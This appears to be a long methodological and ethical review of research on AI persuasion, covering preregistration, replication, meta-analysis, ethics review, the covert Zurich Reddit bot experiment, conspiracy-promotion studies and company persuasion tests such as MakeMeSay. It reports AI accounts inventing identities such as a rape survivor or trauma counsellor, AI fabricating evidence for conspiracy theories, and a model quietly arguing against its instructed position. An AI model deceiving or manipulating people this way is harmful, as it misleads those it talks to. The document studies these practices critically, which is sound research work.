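For the yes-or-no coding, the researchers counted support as a vote for the payment and every other answer, including a neutral one, as a vote against. This set an easier standard for the AI when it argued against UBI, because it could win a vote by moving a supporter to neutral. Moving an opponent to neutral counted for nothing when it argued for UBI. The AI argued against UBI with 903 of the 1,422 people in the covert group, so the easier standard applied to most of them. A reasonable alternative, such as leaving out neutral answers, could have given figures other than 1 and 21. The results in SDs don't depend on this choice.

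The plan allowed the analysis of predicted openings only if people in the top third had received at least twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third. The researchers were supposed to check this before exporting any outcomes, but they did so about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already looked at preliminary results. The delay is less serious than it sounds because the check used only conversation logs and the analysis it allowed found nothing, so someone bending the rules to get a positive result would have gained little.

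Velez and colleagues cancelled the second survey because the covert effect was small. This was the most consequential change, because the decision depended on the results. It was sensible for the covert effect, since there would have been almost nothing left to measure four weeks later. But it also removed the only chance to find out whether the large effect of the open chat lasted. The gap between the two effects was tenfold on the day, and knowing the gap a month later could have changed how worrying each kind of persuasion looks.

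Accidents can also force researchers to depart from their plan. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, a technical fault replaced a campaign video against the minimum wage with a blank page. The researchers moved the people who saw the blank page into the placebo group and borrowed the video's effect from their earlier study. Reweighting the earlier participants to resemble the new ones reduced that effect from 9.7 percentage points to 5.9. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, so the adjustment widened their lead over the video from 3.9 points to 7.7. The immigration result is much stronger evidence that chatbots beat campaign videos, because a computer assigned people to one or the other. In that comparison, the chatbots' effect was 20.3 points and the video's was 13.5.

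### Counting people and sharing data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues corrected their 2025 paper in Science, the British study of 707 issues, to distinguish the number of responses from the number of participants. The study collected 76,977 responses, some of them from people who took part more than once.

A second response from the same person adds less information than a response from someone new. Suppose people differ in how easily an AI persuades them, with an SD of 10 points. If 200 responses come from 200 people, the chance of having drawn unusually persuadable participants adds a standard error of 10 ÷ √200 = 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points if they come from 50 people. With tens of thousands of participants, this error is less than 0.1 points, so correcting for repeat participation hardly affects the study's average. Returning participants may also remember the earlier arguments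 or know what kind of study to expect. Researchers should report the number of people as well as the number of responses, and identify in their statistical analysis which responses came from the same person.

Mistakes like this are easier to correct when readers can see the data, and so are fabricated results. In December 2014 Science published *When contact changes minds*, by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at UCLA, and Donald Green, who had helped run the New Haven canvassing experiment. It reported that one conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made Californian voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted for months. Few studies in political science had found such large and lasting persuasion.

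David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, tried to run a similar study and couldn't get nearly as many people to answer their surveys. When they contacted the survey company that had supposedly done the work, it had no knowledge of the project. They and Peter Aronow of Yale then examined the data file LaCour had posted. The first round of ratings closely matched an existing national survey, and the later rounds looked like the first with artificial noise added. Green, who had never handled the original data, asked Science to retract the paper. LaCour stood by the findings but could not produce the raw data, and the journal retracted the paper in May 2015.

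Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment, published in Science in 2016 as *Durably reducing transphobia*. In Miami, 56 canvassers talked to 501 voters for about ten minutes, either about prejudice against transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. The conversations about prejudice reduced it, and the effect lasted at least three months. LaCour and Green's retracted paper had reported that only gay canvassers produced lasting change, but in Miami canvassers who were not transgender were effective too.

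The retracted paper misled readers for only five months because LaCour had posted a data file that others could check. Researchers running a chatbot study can publish much more, including the random assignments, the instructions given to the AI and, with personal details removed, every conversation. Readers can then check whether the AI made the arguments the researchers describe.

### Repeating a study after the model has changed

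A canvassing study can be repeated with new canvassers and new voters, but a chatbot study may be impossible to repeat because the company has withdrawn or updated the model. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, several leading models argued for the theories when told to, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. A team that repeated the study with only GPT-5.2 would conclude that AI can't promote conspiracy theories, even if the earlier finding about the other models was sound.

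A model's name isn't enough to identify it. In the British study of 707 issues, two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.2 points in how much they changed people's views. Models with downloadable weights are easier to study over time because researchers can keep a copy and run the same version years later. Including one such model in every study, alongside the newest commercial ones, would give later researchers a baseline.

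A replication can test the same model on new people to check whether the original finding was real. It can also use the same design on a new model to check whether the finding applies to AI in general or only to one product. If a study changes both and gets a different result, researchers can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or was specific to the first model.

Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment included an example of the second kind. They gave new models the exact instruction that had worked best in the British study, to use facts and evidence, and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. Averaged over the models, the facts-and-evidence instruction made no clear difference. The table shows the results of their second experiment, in percentage points added to the share of people on the AI's side.

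| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the other. The paper's stable ranking, with Claude at the top and Grok at the bottom, therefore appears only after averaging across the two instructions. A developer who tested only one prompt could have reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-5 from one who tested only the other.

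The standard errors in the table run from about 2 to 5 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that the information instruction helped Claude and Grok, but in the larger first experiment their gains were less than one point, well within the margin of error. The drop for OpenAI's models is more convincing because it appeared twice, at 4.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.4 for GPT-5. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to take concrete action, such as calling their representative, and attitudes shifted more in conversations with more of this urging. That might explain the drop, but an AI may also suggest calling a representative because the person already seems convinced.

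It is harder to judge whether the British result failed to replicate, because the American experiments covered two issues instead of hundreds and counted supporters instead of averaging ratings. Testing an older GPT-4o alongside the new models on the same issues would have helped show whether the difference in results came from the models or the method.

Researchers also need to work quickly, because new models come out often. According to Linch, studies published before June 2026 had tested only models from 2024 and 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le ran their second experiment partly because new models had come out soon after they launched the first. Any study will soon be out of date, but if researchers publish their materials, others can repeat the study on each new model for little more than the cost of recruiting participants.

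### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis combines the estimates from many studies. It usually gives each study a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. More precise studies get more weight, but if the true effects vary a lot, no single study can dominate the average.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the AI's favour, with a range from −0.05 to 0.09. The results fit better with AI being more persuasive in some comparisons and less in others than with the two being equally persuasive everywhere, because chance would not explain about 76% of the variation between the results.

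Some of that variation comes from what the studies compared. The human comparisons included paid quiz partners, campaign material and real foreign propaganda. Two of the 12 comparisons measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation between studies by the model, the subject, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. None of these had a significant effect alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, and conversation appeared to give AI a large advantage. But the combined analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and they warn that it may be fitting noise.

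The mix of studies makes this worse, because every GPT-3 comparison used single messages and every Claude comparison used conversations. Only the four GPT-4 comparisons included both, and in those the conversations were all about politics and the single messages were all about health. The data can therefore hardly separate the effect of conversation from the effects of model and subject. The paper also counts seven single-message comparisons in one place and eight in another, which could matter when there are only 12 comparisons in total.

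Tadepalli uses the combined analysis to explain why newer studies, which test the latest models in live conversation, find AI more persuasive than humans. The analysis supports the part about conversation, as far as it can be trusted, but not the part about newer models, because GPT-3 came out as more persuasive than GPT-4 once the researchers adjusted for the other factors. That result is probably a sign of overfitting. Contests between AI and debaters on the same issues are much better evidence about current models, but the meta-analysis couldn't include them because its search ended in May 2025.

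A living review avoids this problem by adding new trials as they appear. Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of one, the *AI Trials Observatory*, in November 2026. It covers randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its estimate that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average across nine trials. This estimate measures how much AI lowers belief, whereas the meta-analysis compares AI with people.

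Neither kind of review can use results that researchers don't report properly. Hölbling and colleagues had to leave four studies out of their meta-analysis because the papers lacked basic statistics, such as averages and standard deviations, and their authors did not supply enough information when asked. Including those four would have given the meta-analysis 11 studies instead of seven.

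## Getting ethical approval and protecting participants

A successful persuasion study leaves participants with different opinions, and some of the claims that persuaded them may be false. University researchers therefore usually submit their plans to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, before recruiting anyone. The table shows what a board might ask about the traffic-charge experiment.

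| Subject | What the board asks | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | What will people know before they agree? | They will chat with an AI that may try to persuade them and may be wrong |
| Deception | What will researchers hide, and why? | The topic and the other group's chat, because knowing them could change people's answers |
| Risk to participants | Could the chat upset or mislead them? | Software flags distressing chats so that a researcher can step in |
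| Risk to others | Could it affect people who never agreed to take part? | Hardly, unless the city is about to vote on the charge |
| Withdrawal | Can people change their minds? | They can leave at any time and have their data deleted after the debriefing |
| Data protection | Who will see what people type? | Only the team, until it has removed personal details |
| Debriefing | When will people learn the truth? | Straight after the final rating, with any false claims corrected |

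Withdrawal can bias the results in the same way as attrition if people in the persuasion group delete their data because they felt manipulated. Researchers should honour requests to delete data and report how many came from each group.

### What "exempt" means

In the United States, the Common Rule covers federally funded research on people, and many universities apply similar standards to their other studies. Research classed as "exempt" doesn't have to meet most of the rule's requirements, including full review by an institutional review board. At universities, the board or its staff usually decides whether a study qualifies, so someone has usually looked at an exempt study.

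One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to take part. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to do lasting damage, and researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. If researchers mislead participants about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only if the participants were told beforehand that they might be misled and agreed to it.

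A ten-minute chat about a traffic charge would probably qualify as exempt. But boards at Yale and Columbia also deemed an eight-week covert persuasion experiment exempt, and MIT's board did the same for experiments in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories. Readers therefore can't learn much from an exemption about what participants went through or how researchers protected them.

Under the American Political Science Association's ethics principles, adopted in 2020, researchers can't outsource ethical judgement to review boards. The principles also say researchers should generally seek consent from the people they directly engage, especially if the risk is more than minimal or those people might well refuse. Researchers should also consider a study's wider social effects, and generally not compromise the integrity of political processes without the consent of the people they directly engage.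 If they depart from the principles, they should explain why when they publish.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The covert Reddit experiment that Linch cites took place on r/changemyview, which has about 3.8 million members. Posters award a "delta" to users whose replies change their view. The forum prohibits undisclosed AI-written comments.

In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich presented a four-study project to a faculty ethics committee, including one study that would use AI chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its advice, which was not legally binding, was that the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

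The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the researchers told neither the forum's members nor its moderators. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts, but 21 were soon "shadow-banned", which hid their posts from other users. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas.

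The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how it produced the comments. A computer randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

- **Generic:** The AI saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** The AI also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
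- **Community-aligned:** A model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

For each post, the software generated 16 possible replies and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it went online. The instructions for guessing personal traits included a false assurance that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

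The AI often invented personal experiences to support its arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the AI claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. It also posed as a trauma counsellor.

The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to apologise and to advise against publication. They also objected that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its original plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but the committee had no legal power to block publication. The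 moderators told the forum on 26 April in a post archived in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025).

Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Within days, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. They later apologised for the discomfort they had caused.

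### The defence and the critics' answer

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent. People in earlier experiments knew they were taking part in research and were often paid, whereas the targets of real propaganda don't know they are being targeted. The team chose a forum where people ask for opposing arguments, and considered its own 10 to 15 posts a day negligible among about 7,000. The university's ethics committee at first took a similar view, telling the forum's moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important enough to publish.

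The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone there. But the researchers were right that their experiment could answer a question that OpenAI's test could not, because paid raters who judge an argument aren't having their own opinions challenged by a stranger.

The researchers had a much weaker case for not asking the moderators. The moderators said they would have declined, and an expected refusal is a reason to ask. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explains that a committee can sometimes waive individual consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough. Researchers must also tell participants about the study as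 soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission as well, just as researchers who want to work in a school ask its administration.

Hurst admits that a committee might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. The researchers' own check didn't prevent it either. Someone reading a comment for harmful content may approve a sympathetic account of abuse, because what makes it harmful is that it was made up. A board could prohibit the AI from claiming any personal experience and ask to see sample conversations before the study starts.

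Even a small number of AI posts could harm the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to humans there, and whether the forum can work if they don't. Thirteen accounts are enough to create that doubt, since members can't tell which other accounts are fake. An ethics committee that considers only the people who received AI replies would miss this harm.

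It was also unclear who was responsible for the study. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. Yet the team had told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study. An approval should state who supervises the work and what happens if the researcher moves. The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation. European and Swiss law both give extra protection to data about ethnicity and political views.

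The decision not to publish had limited effect. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics in 1,532 of the comments.

### What a delta measures

A delta shows that someone publicly credited a comment with changing some part of their view. In one example, a person who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave a delta to a commenter who had raised factors they hadn't considered, but they may still have favoured the policy. A delta doesn't show how much someone's view changed or whether the change lasted, and awarding one is partly good manners in a forum built around them.

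The draft reports how often comments earned one.

| Who wrote the comment | Earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% |
| Ordinary human commenters | 2.7% |

The computer assigned posts at random only among the three kinds of AI reply. The figure for human persuasiveness comes from ordinary comments, whose writers chose which posts to answer. The headline finding, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, therefore comes from a non-randomized comparison.

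Part of the gap could come from how the draft appears to average the human comments. Suppose one post attracts 10 human comments and another attracts 90, and each poster awards one delta to a human. The human success rate is 2 out of 100, or 2%. An AI that replies once to each post, and is as good as the average human commenter there, has about a 10% chance of earning a delta on the first post and a 1% chance on the second. Its average is about 5.6%, nearly three times the human rate, with no advantage in skill. The researchers checked that their results held after accounting for how quickly comments appeared, and across topics and levels of readability, but none of these checks directly corrects for the number of competing comments.

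The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to, because the posts were later deleted. If the three AI groups were equal in size, about 15% of the remaining posts produced a delta. Counting every deleted post as a failure would reduce that to less than 7%. A fair comparison would have to count deleted posts with human comments the same way.

The team randomly assigned posts to receive personalised or generic replies, but with only about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error on the 1.2-point difference is roughly 8 points. The team had profiled people without their knowledge, and could not tell whether this made the AI more persuasive.

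A better experiment would randomly assign each post to an AI reply or a human-written one, posted from similar accounts after the same delay. Leaving some posts without either would show whether the replies persuaded people whom other commenters would not have. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." Here the flawed comparison weakens the main justification for going ahead without consent, which was the value of the results.

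### Asking for consent without giving everything away

In their eight-week chatbot experiment, Velez and colleagues also tested covert persuasion, but with people who had agreed to take part. They told participants how long the study would last, what they would earn and that they might encounter persuasive information. They did not reveal the topic or who would receive the hidden arguments. Their software immediately alerted the team to sensitive or unsafe conversations so someone could respond.

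This kind of consent makes a study less realistic, because people who expect persuasion may be more sceptical. But participants still used the chatbot for weeks on their own tasks. Researchers could adapt the approach by inviting people to a private forum and telling them that some members may be AI accounts with invented identities. The forum would be less natural than r/changemyview, but anyone who met an AI posing as a trauma survivor would have accepted that possibility before joining.

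Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini involved more deception. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance and health studies that they were testing new AI platforms. In the policy studies, they invented the non-profits that people could donate to. They prevented participants from leaving the browser window during the study so that nobody would look up the organisations. At the end, everyone had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz to check that they had understood it.

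Using invented funds and supplements is a good way to limit harm because participants can't buy them afterwards. The policy studies offered less protection because their proposals concerned real issues, such as facial recognition. The quiz can show that participants know what happened to them, but not that the manipulation has stopped affecting their opinions.

An internal board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Companies that pay for their own research usually fall outside the Common Rule, so such a board may be the only formal check. Without one, a company can face the kind of criticism Facebook did in 2014 for secretly altering people's newsfeeds to study their moods. But the company whose model is being tested still runs the board. Publishing the board's conditions and objections, or having a university board review the study too, would let outsiders judge how independent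 the internal board is.

### Can a debriefing undo the persuasion?

Few persuasion studies measure belief again after the debriefing, but Costello and colleagues did so in their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. Participants rated their belief in a theory, such as the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft, before and after an AI that was allowed to invent evidence argued for or against it. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate.

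The researchers gave a two-stage debriefing to everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they rated the theory a third time.

The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Among people who had heard the case for the theory, the debriefing then lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it started. When the ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the debriefing, to about 3 points below where it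 started.

This is strong evidence that a specific, personal correction can reverse the immediate damage on average, but it doesn't show that everyone recovered. If 80% of people finished 10 points below their starting belief and 20% finished 11 points above it, the average would still be 5.8 points below. A board should ask what share of people end up believing a false claim more than they did at the start, and what the researchers will do for them.

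The third rating also came minutes after participants learned that the AI had probably misled them, when the answer the researchers wanted was obvious. All the ratings took place in one session, so the experiments can't show whether the old arguments regain some of their force once people forget the correction. A follow-up a month later would help with both problems. Everyone in the conspiracy group received both the written notice and the second conversation, so it is also unknown whether the notice alone would have been enough.

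Correcting false claims in a debriefing doesn't address true claims that mislead. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. A debriefing for such a study needs to supply the missing context as well as list the errors. It may also have to cover conspiracy theories that weren't discussed, since exploratory results from the earlier experiments suggest that the AI's arguments increased belief in those too.

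A debriefing that leaves people believing a claim less than they did before the study is harmless when the claim is false, as the great majority of these theories were. It would be a problem in the traffic-charge study, where the debriefing would leave people less supportive of the charge than when they started. For political opinions, researchers should reveal the AI's aim, correct any false claims it made and let people weigh the arguments themselves.

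Participants who close the browser before the study ends may miss the correction. Researchers can send it to them through the survey company, and should tell participants at the start to expect it.

### Arguing for a candidate a week before an election

Suppose that, a week before a mayoral election, researchers want 1,000 voters to chat with an AI that supports Lopez, while another 1,000 discuss houseplants. If the chat adds 3 percentage points to Lopez's support and the effect lasts until polling day, Lopez gains 30 votes. If all 30 come from the rival, Grant, the gap between them changes by 60.

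Participants face little risk, so a board that considers only them might approve the study. But the election result affects everyone in the city, and neither Grant nor the other voters agreed to the experiment. Even the political scientists' principle doesn't cover them, because it refers to the consent of people the research directly engages. The board should ask how close the race is. Sixty votes are very unlikely to change the outcome if recent mayors won by 9,000 votes, but they could decide the race for a council seat that last changed hands by 40 votes.

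In 2014, political scientists from Stanford and Dartmouth sent about 100,000 Montana voters a flyer that bore the state seal and placed candidates in a non-partisan judicial election on a left–right scale. The universities apologised, and a state official later found that the mailing had broken campaign law. An ethics board reviewing a similar study should therefore ask for a lawyer's opinion as well as a statistical plan.

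The researchers could replace the houseplant group with 1,000 people who talk to an AI that supports Grant, much as Lin and colleagues had AIs argue for both sides in their election experiments. If one AI wins 30 votes for Lopez and the other wins 20 for Grant, Lopez's net gain is 10 votes instead of 30. The researchers could still measure the difference between the groups, but not how much each AI moved people compared with a neutral chat.

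Balance doesn't help a voter who changes sides because of a false claim. The board should require that the AI use accurate information and that the researchers check its claims and correct any errors before participants leave. Delaying the debriefing would preserve the effect for a follow-up after the election, but some people would then vote based on a claim the researchers knew was false.

The board should also ask why the chats have to happen in the final week. If the aim is to compare two models, the researchers can run the study months earlier or recruit people from elsewhere who can't vote in the race. If they want to know whether voters are harder to persuade just before an election, they do need the final week. In that case, a board could reasonably approve the balanced version in a race that isn't close, with immediate debriefing, and reject the version that argues only for Lopez.

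## Judging automated tests and company evaluations

AI developers can avoid most of these ethical problems by testing persuasion without trying to persuade real people. In an automated evaluation, another model, a trained scorer or a fixed rule rates how persuasive a model is. For the traffic charge, a chatbot might argue with a second model playing a sceptical driver, and the developer would record how far the second model raised its rating.

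The main criticism of tests built by machine learning teams is that they often measure something other than persuasion. When a model plays the person being persuaded, such as a driver, it has nothing at stake and may give way to arguments that wouldn't move a real person. Some company tests use people, but only to judge how persuasive a text seems. Developers also tend to report the result as a general persuasiveness score, though each test covers one narrow task.

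### OpenAI's ratings and games

Until it stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, OpenAI tested its models with posts from r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025, the company collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Paid or volunteer raters saw a post with one reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated:

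percentile = probability that a random AI reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI would have called a model clearly superhuman only if it scored well above the 95th.

In its test, OpenAI didn't ask raters for their own views before and after they read a reply, so the results couldn't show whether anyone was persuaded. One of the posts argued that guests should take their shoes off by default, and a rater who has never cared about shoes could give a reply full marks without changing any opinion. A percentile also doesn't show the size of an effect. If every human reply moved readers by 1.0 to 1.2 points out of 100, an AI reply that moved readers by 1.3 points would outrank every human reply.

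A text can also seem persuasive without being well argued. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports on 192 debates on British politics between 13 people and nine versions of language models. When raters compared how persuasive the debaters were, the nine models took the top nine places. The models ranked substantially lower when software picked the winners by formal rules of argument. Neither seeming persuasive nor winning by those rules is the same as persuading people, so the debates don't show which debaters would have changed more minds.

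OpenAI also used two games between models. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. In MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword such as "crate". The tested model must not say the word first, and it loses if GPT-4o can identify the word afterwards.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, shows how much the result depends on what the developer counts. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment most often, in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations. But deep research, OpenAI's research agent, collected the most money, 21% of the total available, because GPT-4.5 often asked for only $2 or $3. Deep research did much worse at extracting codewords in MakeMeSay, where it won 24% of its games, while GPT-4.5 won 72%.

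Neither game has a human target. GPT-4o can't spend the $100, so it loses nothing by giving it away. In MakeMeSay the target doesn't have to believe anything new, so the game mostly tests whether a model can steer a conversation and hide its aim. OpenAI conceded in the same document that real-world persuasion risks depend not only on persuasive writing but also on how people personalise and distribute the content, and on repeated exposure. The company said it was reconsidering its approach.

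### Anthropic's written arguments

Anthropic came closer to measuring persuasion in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words supporting it, and rated it again. The study had 3,832 participants and used 56 claims on 28 topics, such as whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions. Anthropic chose topics on which few people had firm views. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those by human writers.

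The study's weakest part was its control. To check for careless or biased answers, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their ratings. But someone who raises their rating of a claim about AI companions by a point to be helpful is unlikely to do the same for the freezing point of water. A better control group would have read about an unrelated subject and rated the same 56 claims before and after. The comparison between AI and human writers is more reliable because helpful participants would have raised their ratings for both.

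Anthropic conceded most of the other limitations. It had tested single messages instead of conversations, and its human writers were not experts. Participants might have stuck close to their first rating or tried to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The company also did not measure whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

Anthropic also tried to automate the study by having models rate the arguments, but the models' scores did not match human judgements well. The company suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or understand too little about social life to judge persuasion.

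### What companies report now

Companies still test persuasion in very different ways. Google DeepMind bases its manipulation testing of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its experiments with human participants. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) includes only one manipulation test, MakeMeSay. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, and the earlier Grok 4 won 13%. xAI called the test "particularly simple" and concluded from the poor score that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

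That conclusion may not follow, because evidence from people suggests that a model can persuade them without being good at MakeMeSay. Grok 4 loses 87% of its codeword games. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, it was the least persuasive of four models on the minimum wage, yet it still raised the share of people on its side by 10.7 percentage points.

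The win rates are also hard to compare with OpenAI's, because xAI used its own Grok 3 Mini as the target instead of GPT-4o. xAI seems to have dropped the test by August. The contents list of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes hacking, biology and sycophancy, but not persuasion or manipulation.

### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

If automated tests all measured a general ability to persuade, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) checked this in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used GPT-4.1-mini for any simulated targets and GPT-4o for any judges.

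The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability, which the researchers measured with one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and another of instruction following. A value of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Test | The model's task | What determines the score | Correlation with capability |
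|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | The target's rating before and after | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | A judge model | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | The target's stated intentions | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | A scorer trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
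| MakeMeSay | Get the target to say a codeword | Whether the target says it unawares | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant target into a harmless request | A judge model | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the target out of money | Dollars received | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the target of a false fact | The target's answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer among three models | The other models' answers | Not calculated |

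Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

To compare two rankings, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, and n is the number of models. The average correlation between two tests was 0.25, excluding Mislead Debate, whose scores were unreliable. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's ranks on two tests typically differ by about 5.3 places. If the rankings were unrelated, the typical difference would be 6.1 places.

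### Could chance explain the disagreement?

Psychologists expect two measures of the same thing to agree, a property called convergent validity. A common benchmark is a correlation of at least 0.7. The correlations between the automated tests fell far short of that, but noise could have lowered them, as it could in the petition studies. To estimate each test's reliability, Dementaviciute and colleagues split its items into two random halves and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. They corrected for noise by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities.

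For example, if two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and correlate at 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.25 ÷ √0.72 ≈ 0.29. Correction also raised the average correlation across the eight reliable tests to only 0.29. Noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.25 only if the tests had reliabilities of about 0.36, but all eight had reliabilities of at least 0.82.

The choice of models affects the average correlation more than noise does. Allowing for that choice gives a range of 0.00 to 0.50, entirely below 0.7. Most of the agreement came from nearly all the tests placing the small models near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, which regulators worry about most, the average correlation was zero, though this figure is uncertain because five models of similar ability are hard to rank.

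Because the correlation is low, a developer shouldn't use one of these tests to describe a model's persuasiveness in general. Each test may still be sound, just as sprinting and swimming races can both be fair even though they rank athletes differently.

### Refusals and general capability

Part of the disagreement comes from models that refuse some tasks but not others. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, so Claude Fable 5.1, which refused every game of MakeMeSay, appeared unable to win. When they left out refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

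Models can also refuse without saying so. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Counting only the paragraphs that argued as instructed also brought the test's ranking of models much closer to the other tests' rankings. But models may be more willing to defend false claims that sound plausible, so the 91% may overstate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would convince the target if it defended the rest.

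A low manipulation score can mean that a model can't manipulate or that it refuses to. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests that didn't require manipulation, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests that did. Refusals protect people using the ordinary product, but they offer much less protection against someone who finds a way around them or steals the model and retrains it. To measure ability alone, developers can test a version that rarely refuses.

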